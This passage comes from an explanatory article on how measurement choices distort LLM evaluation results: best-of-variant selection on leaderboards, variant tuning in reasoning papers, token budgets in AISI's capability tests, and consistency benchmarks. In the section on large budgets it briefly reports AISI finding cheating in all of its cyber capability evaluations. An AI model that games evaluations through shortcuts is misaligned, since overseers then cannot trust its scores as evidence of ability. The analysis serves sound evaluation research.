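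Suppose *k* variants all have the same true score, and each measured score has a random error with standard error σ. The errors average zero across all the variants, but the winner tends to be one with a large positive error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winning score exceeds the truth by an average of *m*ₖσ, where

*m*ₖ = ∫ *x* · *k* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*k*−1) d*x*.

Here φ(*x*) is the probability density of one error at *x*, measured in standard errors, and Φ(*x*)^(*k*−1) is the chance that all the other errors are smaller. The factor *k* is there because any variant could be the winner.

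Variants of the same method usually share some of their luck, for example because they all answer the same questions. If any two errors have correlation *r*, each error can be written as

σ(√*r* · *c* + √(1 − *r*) · *u*ᵢ),

where *c* is the luck that all variants share and *u*ᵢ is specific to variant *i*. Shared luck raises or lowers every score equally, so it cannot affect which variant wins, and it averages zero. Only the second part contributes to the bias, which becomes *m*ₖσ√(1 − *r*).

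| Variants tried | Bias with independent errors | With correlation 0.5 | With correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.59 | 0.71 |

The first few variants add the most bias, since going from 4 to 27 only doubles it. Even a thousand independent variants, which an AI agent running experiments could easily try, would raise the bias to about 3.2 standard errors.

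*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the same formula to Chatbot Arena. In a sample with a median of 163 votes per model, reporting the best of 27 equally good variants would add about 45 points to the score. With 3,464 votes, the median for a model at launch, it would add about 10. Dividing those 10 points by 2.00 gives a standard error of about 5 points at launch. LMArena's estimate of 11 points for 50 variants implies nearly the same error (11 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 4.9).

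A company that tested 27 similar variants and reported the best therefore probably gained around 10 points from luck, much less than the simulation suggested. That could still change a model's rank, since four models placed between two identical copies that scored 17 points apart. The bias in Meta's own score is unknown, because the variants' scores are not public and the 27 variants may not all have been candidates for the same entry.

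Messing also considered leaderboards that use a language model as the judge instead of human voters. With one judge and one prompt, the best of 27 variants would still gain about 41 points at 3,464 votes per model, because more votes don't reduce the error from choosing that judge and prompt. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced the projected gain to 7 points.

### A different winner on each data set

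A developer can also report the best-scoring variant for each benchmark separately. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

Researchers can do the same with a reasoning method's prompts, numbers of rounds or confidence thresholds. Suppose they try four variants of a method that has no effect, and the variants' scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of 2.5 points. If they report the best variant on each data set, the average "gain" over the baseline will be 1.03 standard errors, or about 2.6 points. Errors in the baseline's score don't change this average, because they are as likely to raise the score as to lower it.

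The results table could look convincing. The method appears to win on a data set unless the baseline happens to get the highest of the five scores, so it wins 80% of the time. It would win on all five data sets about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the variants' errors are correlated at 0.5, the average gain falls to about 1.8 points, which is still as large as some published improvements.

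Adding data sets reduces this bias only if the researchers use the same variant on all of them, rather than choosing the best one for each. With five data sets, the standard error of a variant's average is 2.5/√5, or 1.1 points, so the best of the four variants would gain only about 1.2 points by luck.

### A voting method recalculated with one variant

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports enough detail to show how much such choices can matter. It proposes DeepConf, which aims to improve majority voting by giving less weight to solutions the model generated with low confidence. DeepConf calculates a confidence score for each token from the probabilities the model gave to the most likely candidates. The score is high when nearly all the probability is on one token.

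DeepConf has several ways to turn these scores into a rating for a whole solution. One averages the scores of the least confident tenth of the solution's passages, and another averages the scores of its last 2,048 tokens. The method then keeps either the top 10% or the top 90% of 512 solutions and takes a weighted vote among them. Combining these two ratings with the two cutoffs gives four variants. Fu and colleagues tested all four with three models on four or five benchmarks each, or 14 pairs of model and benchmark.

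Their full table makes it possible to calculate the average gain over ordinary majority voting under different reporting rules.

| Variant used | Average gain over majority voting, in points |
|---|---|
| Best of the four in each combination | +2.9 |
| End of solution, top 10% kept | +2.3 |
| Least confident passages, top 10% kept | +1.3 |
| End of solution, top 90% kept | +0.4 |
| Least confident passages, top 90% kept | −0.4 |

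Using one variant throughout reduces the gain from 2.9 points to at most 2.3. The 2.3 still comes from choosing the best of four variants after seeing the results, and the average gain over all four is 0.9 points. Some of the differences between variants may be real, since keeping only the top 10% did better than keeping 90% with both ways of rating solutions. The 0.9 average therefore probably underestimates the gain from a well-chosen variant.

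The gain also varies a lot between models. The best single variant gained an average of 5.5 points with DeepSeek-8B, but only 0.4 with Qwen3-32B and 0.6 with GPT-OSS-120B. Nearly half of the variant's total gain came from one result, an increase of 14.3 points (about four problems) on a 30-problem mathematics contest. Without that result, the variant's average gain would be 1.4 points.

Fu and colleagues disclosed all four variants and averaged each score over 64 runs, all drawn from the same pool of 4,096 solutions per problem. The paper recommends the 10% filter in most cases and the 90% filter as a safer option when a model is confident in wrong answers. A user without the answer key would struggle to tell which case applies. With GPT-OSS-120B on the same mathematics contest, the best overall variant lowered the score from 92.9% to 88.9%.

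The abstract also reports up to 99.9% accuracy on AIME 2025 and up to 84.7% fewer tokens, but these figures come from different procedures. The 99.9% came from generating all 512 solutions in full, while the version that saved 84.7% of the tokens scored 97.9%. Majority voting scored 97.0%, so even the 99.9% result is an improvement of less than one question out of 30.

Later papers have used the best DeepConf variant as a baseline. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) adopted the confidence measure that had performed best in the original paper. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) ran all the variants and put the best results in its main table. Using the best variant is a cautious choice for a baseline because it makes the comparison harder for the new method. The same figures would be misleading as an estimate of what DeepConf gives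 an ordinary user.

### Choosing how often to add "Wait"

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a model reason for longer by replacing its stop marker with the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work. According to the abstract, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 questions.

"s1: Simple test-time scaling" compares different words for prolonging a model's reasoning, and different numbers of repeats, on the same three benchmarks it uses for its final results. It also defines a method's "performance" as its highest score across runs with different amounts of reasoning. This definition suits a study of how far a method can go, but it makes the reported performance the best of several variants.

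Adding "Wait" twice on every benchmark gave a smaller gain. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 53.3%, a gain of one question instead of two. It stayed at 93.0% on MATH-500 and rose from 57.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. There was equally little evidence for choosing "Wait" over "Hmm", which scored one question lower on AIME and the same on the other two benchmarks.

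The best number of repeats also seems to depend on the model. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), one version of a 7-billion-parameter model performed well with two, four or six repeats but did worse with eight. Another version, trained differently, got worse throughout. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), a newer model trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens wrote more when researchers added "Wait" up to four times, but the extra text did not restore the benefit of longer reasoning. These results suggest that a setting tuned on one model and benchmark needs a new test before it is relied on elsewhere. They don't show that the original gain was luck, because the models were different.

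### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Readers can recalculate results only when a paper reports every variant. Leaderboards usually show one score per model and don't show how many variants the developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore asked how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead stopped being good evidence of a real advantage. They did not try to estimate the actual number.

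The simplest correction for trying many variants is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies a p-value by the number of tests. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks, the top model led by 2.61 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.0045. Since 0.05 ÷ 0.0045 is about 11, the lead remains significant at the 0.05 level if the developer tried up to 11 variants.

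This correction is too strict when variants tend to get the same questions right, because similar variants offer fewer chances of a lucky score. Yang and Chen's method plots the largest acceptable number of variants for each assumed correlation. For the top model, a correlation of 0.42 allows about 13 variants and 0.56 allows about 17. With 27 variants, the number Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, the lead holds up only if the correlation is at least 0.69. That threshold rises to 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs, and 0.85 is higher than any minimum correlation they measured on comparable scores in families of public models.

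The correlation between versions has to be calculated for the score that determines the ranking. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319 questions). When they pooled all the questions, the correlation was 0.90, mostly because MMLU has so many more questions. But the leaderboard weights the benchmarks equally, and a score on fewer questions has more random error, so GSM8K contributed 91% of the error in the combined score. The correlation was only 0.40 for GSM8K and 0.46 for the combined score.

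With 27 variants, a correlation of 0.90 gives a bias of 0.63 standard errors, while 0.46 gives about 1.5, so using the pooled figure of 0.90 would understate the bias by more than half. However, the 0.46 figure comes from treating every question as a separate random draw. When Yang and Chen instead treated whole MMLU subjects as the units of sampling, the correlation for the combined score rose to 0.92. The right figure depends on whether a new test would have new questions in the same subjects or new subjects as well.

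They then examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was not significant even without a correction for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of what their test required. Ordinary noise could explain these leads, so hidden selection hardly mattered. Neighbours on a list of almost 400 models are bound to have similar scores, so the result provides little evidence about models ranked far apart.

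Of the three leads that passed, one would fail if the developer had tried three or more variants. Whether the top model's lead still passes depends on the assumed correlation, and the third lead survived a Bonferroni correction for 27 variants. On a newer version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors survived every correction tried. A large enough lead can therefore be convincing even when the exact number of variants tested is unknown.

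Chance and selection could have produced a lead that fails the test, though the lead may still be real. The figure of 27 variants comes from a different site, and there is no evidence that developers on this leaderboard tried that many. The method also assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any benchmark results. If a developer studies the failures of one version and designs the next to fix them, the calculation no longer gives a reliable limit. This probably applies to many papers on reasoning methods, since researchers often revise a prompt after reading the model's mistakes.

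### Why tuning needs separate questions

Trying variants is a normal and useful part of research. The bias comes from using the same score both to choose a variant and to report how good it is.

Suppose variant *i* has a true score of μᵢ, but scores μᵢ + *a*ᵢ on the development set researchers use for tuning and μᵢ + *b*ᵢ on a separate test set. They choose the variant with the highest development score, so its error *a*ᵢ is probably positive. But the choice doesn't depend on *b*ᵢ, so the winner's test error averages zero, however many variants they tried. In the example with four useless variants, the winner would appear to gain 2.6 points on the development set and, on average, nothing on the test set. If one variant is better, tuning can find it and the test set will give an unbiased estimate of its gain.

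Rerunning the winning variant with new seeds on the same questions only partly substitutes for testing it on new questions, because it may have won by suiting the original ones. For a small exam such as the AIME, researchers could tune on earlier years and report the result on a later one. The debate paper *Let Models Speak Ciphers* tuned its temperature on separate questions, which shows that this is possible on an ordinary budget.

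A test set stays separate only as long as its results don't influence the method. If researchers see a disappointing test score, change the prompt and test again, they are tuning on the test set.

On Chatbot Arena, votes cast after a model's release can serve as separate data. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Scaling Messing's figures to 2,000 votes gives a bias of about 13 points for the best of 27 equally good variants. Combining the original 2,000 votes with 2,000 new ones would only halve this bias, while using the new votes alone would remove it.

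Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every private score and limiting how many private variants each company can test at a time, for example to three. With three equally good variants, the bias would be 0.85 standard errors instead of 2.00, but a company could still test one group after another. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers for the number of candidates and a record of how they fixed the set before seeing any results. They also suggest confirming the winner on independent data, which would work even if the developer miscounted or concealed the number of variants.

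## A government test of frontier models under different budgets and feedback

Picking the luckiest variant makes a score too high, but in a safety test a score that is too low can be more dangerous. Stopping the model too early is a common cause of low scores, and in June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, published a study of it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far scores rise when models get more tokens and more chances to submit an answer. In half of the main runs, the models also learned whether each answer was right.

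### How the test worked

The main experiment used six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). It tested them on five benchmarks: FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many academic fields), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects), TerminalBench (tasks done by typing commands) and HealthBench (medical conversations scored against doctors' criteria).

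AISI added results it had already collected on two cybersecurity tests. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The seven benchmarks cover 12 models in total, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven.

Three simple techniques let the models use far more computation than published tests usually allow. Each run on the main benchmarks had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, and the network attack had up to 100 million. When a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier part. It could also submit up to 999 answers per run, but a separate model ended the run if it found three or more equivalent submissions in a row.

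After each submission, the software prompted the model to refine its answer or try a different approach. In the no-feedback condition, it displayed only "Your answer has been saved". In the feedback condition, it showed whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, gave a score, and it ended the run at the first fully correct answer. Each model made five runs per task in each condition. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept the set-up simple and treat the results as a lower bound on what the models could do.

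### Gains beyond the usual budgets

To measure what a larger budget adds, the researchers needed a usual budget to compare it with. This was hard to establish because 42 of the 61 published sources they checked gave no token limit. Some sources limited time or the number of turns instead, so the researchers used their own runs to estimate how many tokens a model would have used within those limits. Where the usual budget was a range, they measured from the top of the range.

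The last column of the table shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, calculated by dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget increased. This assumes that multiplying the budget by a given factor always adds the same amount to the score.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, then AISI's (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
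| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe both software benchmarks as having little headroom beyond the usual budgets. For TerminalBench, this is mostly because they raised the budget by only 37%. All six models were still improving at that limit, and the researchers name the benchmark as one of the clearest cases where the tested range was too short. On HealthBench, by contrast, 625 times the usual budget made almost no difference.

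AISI's own summary of the work, *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), gives a very different impression from the paper because it uses a different starting point. It reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks from raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. It also reports that TerminalBench scores kept rising at ten times the budget public evaluations typically report. The paper puts that typical budget at between 932,000 and 7.3 million tokens, so "ten times" is correct for the bottom of the range, but the multiple for the top is 1.4. Both documents are defensible, but people who read only the summary could easily reach the opposite conclusion about software tasks from people who read only the paper.

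The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. AISI used only 12 problems, so each is worth 8.3 points and the average gain amounts to 1.4 problems. The gain also varied widely, with a reported spread of ±11.0 points that seems to describe differences between models. The problems were public, so newer models may have seen them in training. Models have also improved a great deal since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4.

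The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is probably a little too high. The usual 64,000-token limit covers only what a model writes, but AISI's count also includes what it reads, so AISI's starting point was stricter than the published tests.

### What the models gained from knowing they were wrong

Repeated submission raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The table shows the gain in points between the first submission and the end of the run.

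| Benchmark | Without feedback | With correctness feedback |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |

The feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. On the exam, it nearly tripled the gain.

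This resembles the self-correction experiments of 2023, but the cause is different. In those experiments, the answer key helped partly by stopping models from replacing right answers with wrong ones. AISI's scoring removed that risk in both conditions by counting a run as solved if any of its submissions was correct. The 16-point difference on the exam must therefore come from what the models did after a wrong answer. Feedback gave them a reason to try a different answer, while without it 98% of runs ended because the model kept giving the same one.

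Some of that extra success may come from ruling out wrong answers rather than from reasoning. AISI removed the exam's multiple-choice questions for this reason. But open-ended questions can also have only a few plausible answers, and each rejection rules one out. The study has no guessing baseline to show how much this contributed.

Crediting any correct submission also makes the no-feedback scores oracle-style, because the model may have produced the right answer without settling on it. In a footnote, McFadyen and colleagues say, without giving figures, that counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They also say that SWE-Bench Pro was unaffected, but this can be true only if the last submission is the one counted, because the score rose by 12.7 points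 after the first. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

The HealthBench answers were also graded by GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, whose scores differed from those of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they are as often too high as too low. They would cancel out in an average, but the study kept the best-scoring submission from each run. If three answers are equally good and the grading errors are independent, the best of the three scores will be about 0.20 too high on average. Errors on the same question are probably similar, which would reduce the effect. Still, the study counted a HealthBench run as solved if its best score passed 0.38, so grading errors could account for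 part of the gain from resubmission.

The grading of Humanity's Last Exam was much more reliable. The researchers checked a sample of GPT-4o-mini's grades against two stronger models and found that it had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 12% of the right ones. The exam scores are therefore more likely to be slightly low than inflated.

### Dangerous abilities that a small budget can hide

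The cybersecurity results matter most for safety decisions, and their feedback is realistic because an attacker can see whether an attack has worked. All ten models that attempted the capture-the-flag exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens, so a test with a small fixed budget will miss more of a model's ability with each new release.

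AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that models failed about 8% of AISI's tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens but solved them with 50 million. An average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, although a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each. The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

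Evaluators often summarise such results as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a given chance of completing. For the best models, AISI estimated that the horizon for an 80% chance rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Whether a model appears able to do a day of a hacker's work therefore depends on the budget. The 14-hour estimate is less secure than the 2-hour one because it seems to extrapolate beyond any task the models attempted. According to AISI, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours as of May 2026.

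An attacker can spend a large token budget on one long run or many short ones. AISI and Irregular give the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The attacker could instead use the 50 million tokens for 25 short runs. If every task has a 5% chance of success in each run, at least one of the 25 will succeed 72% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁵), compared with 30% for one long run. But if the model always solves one task in twenty in short runs and never solves the rest, repeating them adds nothing.

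McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs that split the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs solved 60.6% of questions and the long run solved 41.7%. On FrontierMath, the short runs solved 65.3% and the long run 62.5%, and the short runs did better only when the total budget reached about 9 to 10 million tokens. Problems that need a lot of work in a single attempt seem to require long runs, so an evaluator who tests only short runs may completely miss a model's ability to solve them.

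The later paper *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with up to 100 million tokens and found that their solutions kept improving, but more and more slowly. Past a certain point, starting again from scratch improved the result more than continuing the same session.

The software around a model can affect its score as much as the budget does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two tests of the same model on a set of unfamiliar interactive environments. With the organisation's standard software, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, it scored 62.7% and the test cost $26,000. With software that preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. An evaluator who only raised the budget for the first version would have spent more and still underestimated the model. AISI used one simple set-up throughout,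 so its scores could be too low for the same reason.

Even AISI's budgets are small compared with what a government could afford. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) put typical safety evaluations at under $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million on running a model. Nobody can routinely test at 100,000 times the current cost, so evaluators would have to extrapolate from cheaper runs. Noam Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, argues for plotting performance against computation and revising companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic high spending. AISI also wants to use cheap runs to forecast the results of expensive ones, but lists the feasibility of this as an open question.

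Large budgets can also inflate scores. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A longer run probably gives a model more chances to find a shortcut, so somebody has to check how it solved tasks late in the run before treating them as evidence of ability.

### One exam result and three safety questions

The results on Humanity's Last Exam can be read in several ways, depending on who is using the model. All the figures below are averages over the six models, and the first two follow from the published gains and the ratios between final and first scores.

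| What counts as success | Score | Whose situation it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| The first submission is right | about 24% | A user who accepts the model's first answer |
| Any submission is right, without feedback | about 33% | Someone who can test a list of answers afterwards |
| Any submission is right, with feedback after each | 49.5% | Someone who can test each answer at once and send the model back to work |
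| Every run is right | not reported, at most about 24% | An organisation that lets the model work unattended |

The 49.5% score is the closest of these to what a well-resourced actor who can check success could reach, which is what matters for misuse. It is too low, since ten parallel runs solved more. It also depends on correctness feedback, which is unrealistic for many of the questions because someone who needs an expert's answer usually can't check it. McFadyen and colleagues also note that such feedback is most realistic where running code or a formal proof can supply it. For slow laboratory work, the first-submission score may be a better guide.

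Most ordinary users see one answer and decide whether to trust it, so the accuracy they get is close to the 24%. A company that advertised 49.5% would promise them about twice that.

The study provides little evidence on the third question, which is what a system does reliably when nobody checks its work. If the models always got the same 24% of questions right, the share answered correctly in all five runs would also be 24%. If every question had a 24% chance of success each time, the share would be about 0.1% (0.24⁵). McFadyen and colleagues report a measure they call reliability, which improved in newer models on every benchmark except HealthBench. But it is the proportion of runs containing at least one correct submission, on tasks the model had already solved at least twice. A run with twenty wrong answers and one right one counts as a success, even though someone who couldn't check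 the answers might have acted on a wrong one.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a stricter measure, outcome consistency, which is whether an agent gets the same result, success or failure, each time it attempts a task. The paper also measures whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources. An agent that takes different steps every time is harder to audit, even if it always gets the right result.

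### Easy questions that models do not always get right

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested the consistency of 18 models directly in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark that Google researchers published in November 2026. It has 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

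| What counts as success | The five best models |
|---|---|
| At least one success in a family | 100% |
| One attempt at one question | 96% to 98% |
| Consistent success across repeated attempts and variants | 85.8% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

The best models have no room to improve on the first measure, but they fail about one family in seven on the last. All 12 models that Kelly and colleagues compared in detail scored at least 98.5% on the first measure, but the lowest score for consistent success was 18.6%.

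Small error rates add up quickly when a model works unattended. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will complete four steps without a mistake 89% of the time, but fifty steps only 22% of the time. A safety case that relies on a model doing something correctly, such as spotting dangerous behaviour in another model, needs this kind of figure.

Kelly and colleagues also affected their scores by keeping an initial question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The benchmark therefore exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general. It may also be unfair to those five models, since some questions are there because those models failed them. The selection suits a benchmark meant to find weak spots, and the difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time is real for these questions.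 But the benchmark doesn't show how large that difference would be on a random sample of everyday tasks.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More computation may not help much with these errors, because extra reasoning improved results on images far less than on text and symbols.

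## What the cases share and where they differ

In all eight cases, researchers had to choose some detail of the measurement that no theory determined, and a different choice gave a different result. The table compares the main choices. "Up" means the choice made a method or model look better than the alternative would have. Sizes are in percentage points unless the table gives another unit.

| Free choice | Size | Direction | Disclosed? | What exposed it |
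|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology: four flexible choices of analysis | False-positive rate of 61% instead of 5% | Up | Rarely | A simulation |
| Self-correction: the answer key decides when to stop | 4 to 48 | Up | Yes | The same loop without the key |
| AIME: any of 32 attempts counts, instead of a vote | 8 | Up | Yes, in the metric's name | A vote over the same attempts |
| GSM8K: debate against one answer, instead of a vote over nine | 11.5 | Up | Yes | A vote with equal responses |
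| HumanEval: three or four problems left out | At most 1.7 for Reflexion, 2.3 for LATS | Probably up | No | Reruns by another team |
| HumanEval: a low GPT-4 baseline for LDB | 12.2 | Up | No, but corrected later | Reruns by another team |
| AIME 2024: a single run on 30 questions | Up to 23 | Either | Varies by paper | 64 runs of one model |
| MATH-500: a weak prompt for the untrained model | About 15 | Up | Yes, in an appendix | Another team's baseline |
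| Chatbot Arena: the best of 27 private variants | About 10 rating points, if all were equally good | Up | The policy was public, the scores were not | Outsiders' record of 5,800 contests |
| DeepConf: the best of four variants on each test | 0.6 to 2 | Up | Yes | The paper's own full table |
| Humanity's Last Exam: the usual token budget | 12 | Down | Often not | A budget of 5 million tokens |

The effect sizes are only roughly comparable, because some rows give the largest effect anyone found and others give an average. Still, larger effects were not more likely to go undisclosed. Kim and colleagues disclosed the stopping rule, which had the largest effect on scores, while the undisclosed gaps in HumanEval made little difference.

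### Disclosed choices that disappear in citation

Even when a paper states a choice, its result can mislead people who see it cited elsewhere, because a citation usually gives one number without its conditions. Yao and colleagues gave the range of the hundred puzzles they used, and Du and colleagues gave their number of questions, but neither detail is likely to appear in another paper's results table.

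A published correction may not help much either, since papers were still repeating Reflexion's 91.0% without qualification two years after Kapoor and colleagues pointed out the missing problems.

Authors also make some choices without noticing. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt, then audited the ranking. Some prompts had results from more than one round of testing, so Sarkar needed a rule for which result to keep. Switching to a second, equally defensible rule changed four of the eight rows and moved the headline figure by 7 points, even though the model outputs were the same. Few authors would think to report such a rule, and readers couldn't work it out from the table.

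### A wrong number, a wrong cause or a different question

Some of the results are wrong in the sense that a careful repeat of the same measurement would give a different value on average. The clearest example is the 75.0% baseline in the first LDB paper. Other examples are lucky runs on thirty exam questions, the top score among many private variants, psychology's false positives, and HumanEval scores with missing problems, which are right for the problems tested but wrong for the whole benchmark.

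In other cases the reported gain is real but the paper credits the wrong cause. Plain voting can explain much or all of the gain from debate, as can plain retries for the coding agents and the answer key itself for self-correction that uses it. Finding the real cause requires a control suited to the suspected cause. Mirzaei points out that Huang and colleagues controlled the information a method receives, while the equal-compute comparison controls how much it computes.

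There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that debate itself causes the gain. Mirzaei cites a result by Choi and colleagues, who studied debates in which all the copies update at the same time. They modelled each copy's belief in the correct answer as a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. If the copies start with an average belief of 60% in the correct answer, a debate may raise or lower that figure, but its expected value stays at 60%. In this model, debate adds nothing to the gain from voting.

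The result doesn't cover every form of debate. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) adds a memory of past experience and estimates of confidence, which could both add information that plain debate lacks. With three agents and three rounds, the method had higher average accuracy than a vote over nine answers on all three models tested. The researchers did not pick a weak baseline, since the nine-answer vote was stronger than the votes over three and six answers that they also tried. But they matched the number of calls rather than tokens, so the comparison doesn't account for the extra tokens each agent reads from the other agents' answers.

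In the remaining failure, the number is correct but measures something other than what the reader assumes. Pass@k measures whether a pool of attempts contains a correct answer, not whether the user receives it. A safety score measured at a small token budget is accurate for someone who uses few tokens but too low for a determined attacker. The Llama 4 model that came second on Chatbot Arena may have deserved its rank, but it was not the model people could download.

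The choice of metric can change which method ranks first. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compared several versions of a harness, the software that calls a model repeatedly and manages its work. Each version attempted each of the same 300 HotpotQA tasks 128 times. The version with the highest pass@1 did not have the highest pass@128, so a developer who wants reliable answers and one who wants at least one success on as many tasks as possible would choose different versions.

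An exact rerun can expose a wrong number, but not the other two failures. For example, anyone who repeats the self-correction loop with the answer key will get the gain again.

### Whether progress in reasoning is an artefact

So many gains shrink under audit that one could suspect progress in reasoning consists mostly of favourable choices. A study from outside the eight cases, cited by Mirzaei, supports this suspicion. Preet and colleagues tested eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice benchmarks and found that plain prompting did as well or better in most configurations.

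The best evidence against this suspicion comes from FrontierMath, which the research group Epoch AI publishes. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位, the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The kinds of choices in the table above could have contributed to this rise, but we can put rough limits on how much.

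Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, reducing the private set from 48 problems to 41 (two more are public). Errors may have kept the early scores down, but at launch all models together had solved only three problems, or about 10% of the other 29 if all 19 faulty problems were impossible as first written. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% matches 40 of the 41 remaining problems, or 83% of the original 48 if all seven removed problems count as failures. Even under both of these assumptions, the rise is more than 70 points.

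Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records a tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025. McFadyen and colleagues measured a gain of about 12 points on FrontierMath from a tenfold increase, though on few problems and at larger budgets. Selecting the best of a thousand equally good variants would overstate its true score by at most about 25 points, because the standard error of a score on 41 questions is at most about 8 points.

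A leak of the problems is a more serious worry, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it could not. The difference was not statistically significant, but a leak would have favored the problems that OpenAI could see. Anthropic had no such access, and its Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% on the revised set.

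Epoch AI requires one final answer per problem, so the 97.6% is also not an oracle-style score. But the news that AI had solved every problem in Tier 4 was based on an oracle-style count, in which a problem counts as solved if any model solved it on any attempt.

Tests on unpublished problems confirm that reasoning has improved, at least in mathematics. First Proof (2026), a project in which experts grade AI systems' proofs, gave five systems ten new research problems in October. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, two more than OpenAI's model solved in the previous batch.

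### Why models can improve while methods remain unproven

The size of the gains explains much of the contrast between the cases. A gain of 70 to 90 points would still be clear despite a poor prompt, an unlucky seed and a few faulty questions. Most papers on reasoning methods report gains of 2 to 15 points, and any one of those problems can produce a gain of that size.

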